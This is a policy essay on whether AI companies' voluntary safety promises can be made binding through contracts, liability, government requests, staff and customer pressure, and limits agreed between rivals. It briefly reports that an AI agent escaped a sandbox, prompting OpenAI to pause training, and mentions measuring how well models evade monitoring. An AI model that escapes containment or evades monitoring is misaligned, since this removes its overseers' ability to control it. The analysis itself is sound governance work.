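Delaying an assessor's report can matter a great deal because models can be released quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, for example, went from a limited preview to general release in 13 days. An assessor that agreed to hold back a report for a month could miss the decision the report was meant to inform. It could refuse the request, but it would then have to consider whether OpenAI would renew the arrangement. Access is valuable to the assessor, and OpenAI can withdraw it more easily than the assessor can replace it, because few other organisations develop models at this level.

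These contracts probably let the assessors sue if the company breaks the terms, but they give the public no such right. An assessor also has little to gain from suing a company whose cooperation it needs. Illinois's audit requirement changes this somewhat, because a developer there can switch auditors but must have one.

In October 2025, OpenAI made written commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can enforce them. It needed the two officials not to oppose its restructuring, since both supervise charities and a non-profit controlled the company. One commitment was that a safety committee of the non-profit's board could require stronger safeguards or halt a model's release. This safety promise became firmer because the officials could obstruct something OpenAI wanted, and few of the promises made in 2023 and 2024 had that kind of backing.

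### Liability for saying something untrue

A company that breaks a published promise can face legal action even if no law required the promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices, and state attorneys general have similar powers. This is how privacy promises became enforceable. In 2011 the FTC charged Facebook with breaking its promises about users' data, and Facebook accepted an order to stop misleading users. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can fine one that violates an order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged violations of its order.

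An FTC case over an AI safety commitment would be harder to win, because the agency must show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. People mostly choose a chatbot for its price and usefulness, so a company could argue that none of its customers relied on a passage in a long technical framework. SB 53 removes this difficulty in California, because its ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk does not depend on what consumers thought. It does excuse statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

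Securities law protects investors in a similar way. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company have long had listed shares, and Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the Associated Press reported. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over an important false statement in its registration documents without proving that it intended to deceive them. Later investors must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that they lost money when the truth became public. These claims can be large. If a company worth $1 trillion lost 2 per cent of its value after investors learned that it had not run the tests it described, shareholders would lose $20 billion.

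Courts distinguish between statements of fact and aspirations. In 2017 a federal appeals court in California rejected a claim by Hewlett-Packard shareholders after the company's chief executive violated the ethics code it had promoted. The court considered such a code inherently aspirational. Boeing, however, had made specific statements about a particular aircraft, and in 2022 it paid $200 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after a fatal crash.

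A developer that writes "we tested this model for help with biological weapons before release" takes a real legal risk if it did no such testing, while "we aim to develop AI responsibly" carries almost none. "We will pause if our safeguards are inadequate" falls between the two. That promise would be deceptive if the company never meant it or falsely claimed to be following it, but the company can usually change its mind if it does so openly. No court appears to have held an AI developer liable for breaking a safety promise. Lawyers who worry about the possibility may well advise companies to promise less and to describe more carefully what they have already done.

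### Government requests that work like licences

In June 2026 the US government obtained restraint from developers without a statute or a contract. On 2 June President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Skadden wrote in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) that the framework could become a basis for more substantial oversight.

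In the first half of June, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disputed the order but took both models offline for all customers. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials were concerned because the model's abilities resembled those of Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software.

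OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI proposed the organisations and the government gave its views on them. Also on 26 June, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to about 100 companies and agencies, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its customers a few days later. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for general release on 7 July, and OpenAI released it on 9 July.

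OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary and said it did not want this kind of access process to become the "long-term default". Legally it was right, because no statute required it to comply. But it had just seen what could happen to a developer that the government considered a risk. If, for example, a two-week delay costs a company 50, and refusing brings a one-in-four chance of an export order that costs 400, then refusing has an expected cost of 100, so the company waits. Scepticism like *Wired*'s about the word "voluntary" was common at the time, and *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* remarked that working with the government on a launch "doesn't seem all that voluntary".

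The government's request also produced a delay that OpenAI's voluntary commitment would not have. OpenAI's framework sets a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and by the company's account the strongest version of GPT-5.6 did not reach it. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

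Whether that counts as hardening depends on which of Abbott and colleagues' scales one uses. The obligation was strong in practice, but its precision was close to zero, at least for outsiders. The benchmark that decides which models the framework covers is classified, and in August the White House decided not to publish the framework itself (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). No third party could settle disputes, because the officials who made the request also decided when the company had satisfied it.

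Keeping the benchmark secret is partly defensible because a published test of hacking ability would help attackers measure and improve their tools, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) concedes. That doesn't justify keeping the procedure secret too. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the result an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Critics also told Fortune that without published criteria or appeals, the government could favour some companies over others. The Senate draft would at least let companies challenge decisions in court.

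### A promise withdrawn

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was one of the first safety frameworks. In it, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures were not adequate for them. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause regardless of what other developers did. In the new version, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts much of the strictest content in the second group. It also commits to regular public reports on risk, some of which outsiders would review.

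Anthropic gave several reasons. It said that if one careful developer stopped while its rivals carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. It also said that tests for dangerous abilities were less clear-cut than it had hoped in 2023, so it was often hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Finally, it had expected governments to follow with binding rules for everyone, but the federal government had not. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone.

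Critics replied that a promise to pause is only useful when pausing would hurt the company, and that Anthropic had dropped its promise just as that became the case. A November 2026 statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", partly because of this decision, and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns about. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the organisers.

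Anthropic's argument about rivals is reasonable, but the company could have kept a conditional promise to pause if its main competitors agreed to do the same and allowed outsiders to check. The Seoul commitments were supposed to be something like that, since 16 competitors promised at the same time not to deploy models whose risks they could not control. When Anthropic said it could not count on the others to stop, it was in effect admitting that their Seoul promises had not reassured it, even though it had made the same promise.

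OpenAI had already loosened its framework in a similar way. In April 2025 it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly announce any adjustment.

The new policy does let outsiders see more. Before reviewing the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR read a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). So Anthropic gave up a promise about its conduct and offered more information about it instead. That information is useful to a regulator or rival that might act on it, but much less useful to someone who was counting on the company to stop.

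SB 53 had been in force for nearly two months when Anthropic changed its policy, and it did not prevent the change. The law requires a company to follow its published framework, but the company may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty for breaking its own rules also gives a company a reason to make them easier to follow. European law is stricter on this point, because the Commission can find a developer's precautions inadequate regardless of what the developer promised in its framework.

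## Would the same pressures make more AI safety promises binding?

Platforms signed binding deals with publishers when walking away would have meant losing something they valued. Whether AI developers come under similar pressure depends on who can impose serious consequences for breaking a safety promise. People who argue about AI safety rarely mention the publishers' experience, so the parallels below are inferences from the platform cases, and the ratings are rough.

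| Pressure | In the platform cases | Nearest counterpart in AI safety | Strength so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the source | Scrapers raised Wikimedia's bills | Harm to people who have no contract with the developer | Weak without a serious accident |
| Less in return | Publishers lost readers | Developers withdraw promises that had won them public trust | Weak |
| Legal risk | Copyright suits | Suits over injuries and false statements | Growing, but untested |
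| Power to withhold | Paywalls and blocked crawlers | Staff, customers, insurers, cloud providers and assessors | Partial |
| Need for a guarantee | Wikimedia's paid feed | Business customers who want assurance | Moderate, for the customers' own risks |
| Rival buyers | Several AI companies wanted news | Developers compete for recruits and customers, but also to release first | Mixed |
| Law or bill | Bargaining laws and regulators' orders | State laws, the EU's AI Act and drafts in Congress | Strong, but contested |

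### A harm with no claimant

A newspaper that loses readers can estimate the loss in dollars and sue. The public wants AI developers to avoid causing harm, but no single party speaks for it. Suppose that careless testing exposes 300 million people to an expected loss of $20 each. The total is $6 billion, but nobody would spend a month campaigning to save $20. *Folha* could settle its own lawsuit against OpenAI, but watchdog groups and attorneys general represent only part of the public and can't settle on everyone's behalf.

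Rising costs also give less warning with AI. Wikimedia saw its traffic grow for more than a year before it limited requests, whereas a dangerous model might do no damage until it did a great deal. Smaller failures do sometimes hurt a developer enough to change what it does. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment used for training. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

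Liability lets injured people claim compensation afterwards, and Anthropic's settlement over pirated books shows that it can make an AI company pay. But in that case the authors could list the books, the law set a minimum sum for each, and Anthropic could afford the total. A developer might not be able to pay for a disaster. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $5 trillion. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. It would refuse to spend $2 billion on a precaution that removed the danger, even though the precaution would prevent $5 billion in expected harm.

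Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants federal law to add safety rules but leave liability intact, so that complying with the rules would not by itself protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, agrees with him on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

### Who could withhold something?

Staff have the clearest power over a developer, because it needs skilled people and its rivals want them too. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has hired many people who were attracted by a particular safety practice. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. This competition for staff is the closest parallel in AI safety to the competition between buyers that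 raised the price of news. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates exaggerate a practice's importance to please Anthropic, and Amodei has an interest in telling this story. Still, it is plausible that employers copy practices that attract recruits.

Constantin reports that 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other AI companies joined a call for restraint in July 2026. Signing a petition does not withhold work, but it shows managers how many people might leave. Employees who own shares in their company lose money if they damage it, and each can hope that someone else will resign first.

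Large customers are the closest parallel to the buyers of Wikimedia's paid feed. A bank that builds a service on an AI model can refuse to sign unless the developer promises certain tests, security measures and prompt notice of failures. The bank could sue over a breach, and the promise would last as long as the bank needed the model. But the bank would insist only on terms that protected itself, such as keeping account numbers secret, and those terms would not stop a stranger from using the same model to design a weapon.

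Insurers have a broader interest, since they pay for harm to third parties. In the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler company inspected the boilers it insured, and owners who wanted cover had to accept the inspections. An AI insurer could likewise demand tests. But it would lack the long accident record that insurers use to set prices, and a developer with billions in cash can go without cover unless a law or a customer requires it.

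Cloud companies and chip makers could impose the harshest penalty by cutting off a developer's computing power, without which it can't train models. They have little reason to do so, because Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so each would be punishing a customer it has invested in. Outside assessors can refuse to approve a model, but this has little effect on the developer unless a law, an insurer or a customer requires that approval.

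If several of these groups asked for the same thing, each would have more influence. A network company can protect one website from crawlers by threatening to block them from many others. Similarly, a standard clause in the contracts of many banks, hospitals and governments could make it expensive for a developer to break its promise to test its models, even if no single customer mattered much.

### Who would notice a broken promise?

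Publishers can find their own articles in a chatbot's answers, though proving how the articles got there may take a lawsuit. The public can't see when a company skips a safety test, but employees might know, as might an assessor with access to the company's systems.

In the earlier example, a developer that could gain 10 by skipping a test, and whose future dealings were worth 16, broke its promise when the chance of exposure was 50 per cent. Suppose an outside assessor would catch the breach 50 per cent of the time and an employee would report it 30 per cent of the time. If the two are independent, the chance that neither exposes it is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35 per cent, so the chance of exposure rises to 65 per cent. The temptation falls to 10/0.65, or about 15.4, which is just below 16, and the developer keeps its promise. It would break the promise again if employees stayed quiet because they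 assumed the assessor had checked.

Much of the behaviour that matters happens before a model is released. In December 2026 Anthropic published a chart that included three internal models from August, September and November. The last of them scored well above its best released model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Outsiders know this because Anthropic chose to publish the chart. A company may already be using such a model to do research or write code, so a check made only at release would come too late for some of the risk.

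### Laws that draw out promises, and promises that hold off laws

In 2000 the economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett proposed a theory of why companies regulate themselves. In their model, companies first choose how much to do voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether a law is worth campaigning for, and if they campaign, the government passes one. A company that does enough at the start can make a campaign not worth the effort.

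Suppose a safety law would be worth 100 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 30. If developers do nothing voluntarily, the public campaigns and ends up with 70. If developers first take voluntary steps worth 75, the law would add only 25, so nobody campaigns. The public ends up slightly better off than if it had campaigned, and developers avoid the rest of the law's burden. If campaigning cost 80 instead, voluntary steps worth 25 would be enough to prevent it, because the law would add only 75. The threat of a law therefore produces less voluntary action when campaigning costs more.

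The theory has some support. Maxwell and colleagues found that American companies cut toxic emissions faster in states where environmental groups had more members. In a 2008 study of the European plastics and paper industries, Héritier and Eckert found that the prospect of legislation gave companies a strong reason to regulate themselves.

The theory fits AI safety badly in one respect. Voluntary action benefits the public only if it lasts. A factory that has installed a filter has little reason to remove it, but an AI developer can quickly withdraw a promise. If it does so after the campaign has broken up, the public loses the benefit and has to organise again. California's journalism fund shrank in a similar way.

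The events of autumn 2026 may show that the threat of law produced voluntary action, or that voluntary action served to prevent a law. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to slow down so that safety work could keep up. On 12 September, the four biggest American AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Seventeen days later, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

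Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the companies signed while the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. The theory predicts voluntary action in that situation. The accord did produce some, since Anthropic cited it when it gave outside assessors more access. It also gave politicians who would rather not legislate something to cite.

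The companies' actions after signing are better evidence of their motives. A company that wanted only to prevent a law would stop asking for one, but in November Amodei published five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. He wrote that Anthropic had already taken some of these steps and hoped "to formalize" them over time. He also wants states to remain free to go further than a federal law in most areas. A weak federal law can prevent a stronger state one, just as a voluntary promise can.

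Critics offer a less flattering explanation, that a law forcing competitors to spend on safety helps a company that already spends heavily on it. Both motives can be real, and the law would bind Anthropic either way. The more useful question for legislators is whether the rules would stop the companies that wrote them from doing something they want to do.

### A hypothetical safety charge

Platforms can reduce Australia's charge on them by signing contracts with publishers. A similar charge on AI developers might make them pay for outside scrutiny even if no particular assessor can force them to. Nobody appears to have proposed the following version of this idea.

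A developer with $10 billion of revenue owes a 1 per cent charge, or $100 million. Each dollar it spends on qualifying independent assessment reduces the charge by $1.50, so spending $66.7 million eliminates it.

| What the developer does | Spent on assessment | Paid as the charge | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires no assessors | 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Spends $40 million | $40 million | $40 million | $80 million |
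| Clears the charge | $66.7 million | 0 | $66.7 million |

Assessors might qualify only if they held no shares in the developer, could see its internal models and were free to publish their findings. The government could spend any money it collected on its own testing.

The rule rewards spending rather than safety, though the amounts look large beside the budgets of non-profit testing organisations. A $20 million assessment that finds nothing earns the same credit as one that uncovers a dangerous flaw, and finding the flaw doesn't oblige the developer to fix it. A developer that already spent $40 million on assessors would have to add only $26.7 million. Publishers wanted money, so paying them was a large part of what the Australian law had to achieve, whereas paying assessors only buys information.

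The charge is also small compared with the gain from releasing a model on time. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in about $833 million a month. If postponing a new model by a month reduced that month's sales by 15 per cent, the developer would lose about $125 million, more than the charge. The scheme could therefore pay people to find a problem without giving the developer enough reason to delay the release until it was fixed.

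Assessors who depend on developers for income might soften their findings to keep the work. A cap like Australia's, which let no single assessor account for more than a quarter of the credit, would force a developer to hire at least four, at up to $16.7 million each, but the developer would still choose all of them. A better rule would give $1.50 of credit for each dollar paid into a common pool, with a public body assigning the assessors, and $1 for each dollar paid to assessors the developer chose. Clearing the charge would then cost $66.7 million through the pool or $100 million through the developer's own choice of assessors, so developers would have a good reason to give up that choice.

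The remaining worry is that developers would leave. Moving an office wouldn't avoid a charge on sales in the country, like Australia's, and no company would abandon $10 billion of sales to avoid a bill of $100 million. Meta could drop news and keep the rest of its business, but an AI developer can't do the same because its business is the model. It could still train its models abroad and might refuse foreign inspectors there. A company that gives its model away for anyone to download would also owe little under a charge on revenue, however dangerous the model was.

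### Limits agreed between rivals

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because it could not rely on competitors to do the same. A joint limit would address that. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example was a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

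Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. But as Constantin points out, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to those that did not. So far, the proposal scores low on Abbott and colleagues' scales of obligation, precision and delegation.

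The developers next discussed precision. Pachocki suggested using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. Developers also call a version of it pretraining loss, because they measure it after the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, they reward the model for solving problems and behaving as they want.

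Even a simple number can be hard to compare across models. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models split words into many more tokens than OpenAI's, according to Davidmanheim's LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 120. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their errors per token are 1.2 and 0.8. A rule that stops training when error falls below 1.0 per token would stop the second model but not the first. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, since both models read the same text.

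Jared Kaplan's objections go deeper. Writing on 4 December, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's figures, published Anthropic's and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that a limit based on loss has three drawbacks:

- **It misses the second stage of training.** OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1, which had much more reinforcement learning, scores 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability against 127 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149. The limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
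- **A developer can manipulate it.** Changes to training can make the loss look worse without making the model weaker, so avoiding the limit would cost almost nothing.
- **It could push developers towards riskier work.** If only the first stage counted, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where Kaplan thinks models are more likely to learn behaviour that nobody intended. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

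These figures come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post. Kaplan would also track what models can do after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

Each company has an interest in the choice of measure. According to Davidmanheim, a limit per token would stop Anthropic sooner than OpenAI, so Anthropic has a reason to dislike it. But Kaplan's examples are all OpenAI models, and the contrast between GPT-4.5 and o3 doesn't depend on how Anthropic splits words. Kaplan's point about manipulation is the most relevant to enforcement. If a company can exceed a limit without this showing in its score, it is in the same position as a scraper that poses as a human reader.

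Competition law is a separate obstacle, because an agreement among rivals to hold back their products looks much like a cartel. French news site Clubic reported soon after the September statements that American specialists were worried about this (Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*). Within days, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

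AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", an attempt by the leading companies to keep challengers out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that sought safety rules and antitrust exemptions at once (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismissed the request as a ruse and proposed rules for safety talks without an exemption.

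American publishers once made a similar request. The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, which members of Congress introduced several times from 2018, would have let them bargain jointly with platforms, but it did not pass. The publishers at least wanted to combine against stronger buyers, whereas the AI companies wanting permission to coordinate are already the strongest in their market.

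Most of the antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed an exemption but saw value in official guidance. One suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan they describe. Another warned that industries had long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A third cited a 1978 Supreme Court case in which an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to weigh that claim against the harm to competition.

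Legally, it is safest for each company to adopt a limit alone, but then each again has to worry about rivals that do not. A statute that imposed the same limit on every company would solve both problems, since companies would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves, but it would not bind developers abroad. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small would take years of slowdown, longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. Amodei also wants talks with China but appears more optimistic about what a domestic slowdown can achieve. Even if Lifland is right, a short, checkable limit could still be worth having, because the United States would have to show that it could verify its own companies' compliance before it asked another country to accept inspection.

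### Rules that age, and promises that shrink

A law can preserve a standard that was weak from the start or that no longer measures what matters. Many AI laws apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, when the EU drafted its AI Act, the first stage of training used 90 to 99 per cent of a model's computing, and increasing that amount reliably made models more capable. Since then, developers have found other ways to improve models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025), a paper from Oxford, raised this objection to computing thresholds as several governments prepared to adopt them.

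California's threshold of 10^26 operations is now an example. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer operations, in many cases far fewer, including some models that were ahead of every competitor. The law also counts later rounds of training, which his figure may omit, so some of these models may still exceed the threshold. Those that do not would not need the report that California requires for each new frontier model, but Anthropic would still have to follow its safety framework if it had ever trained a model above the threshold.

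A fixed threshold can stop applying to the best models within a year, so a statute should state its purpose and let an agency change the numbers. The European Commission can revise its threshold, and New York's financial regulator can write rules under that state's law. France's experience is also a reason to prefer general duties, since Google's commitments on how to treat publishers later covered its chatbot too. An agency that can strengthen a rule can also weaken it, and developers will lobby for that, but this seems a smaller danger than a threshold that goes out of date.

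Companies may also promise less if they expect a court to hold them to it. Google avoided the word "licensing" in its AI agreements with publishers, possibly for that reason. Suppose a developer gains goodwill worth 5 from a strict promise and would lose 20 if a court forced it to keep the promise. If the promise stays informal, the developer can drop it when it becomes inconvenient. It will therefore make the promise only if it thinks the chance of legal enforcement is below 25 per cent.

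Developers' behaviour in 2026 only partly supports this. After California's law took effect, they offered assessors more access and signed a new accord, so the total number of promises did not fall. But their promises to stop have become vaguer. Anthropic's old policy named conditions under which it would pause, whereas Amodei now writes that the company would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely. Outsiders can't check what a company believes, and a court would find such a promise hard to enforce.

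Legislators can limit this by setting a minimum that applies whatever a company has promised, as the EU does, and by enforcing any stricter promises for a fixed period. A developer that promised to pause under stated conditions could then withdraw the promise only with, say, six months' notice. It could still change its mind, but it could not drop the promise as soon as the conditions were met.
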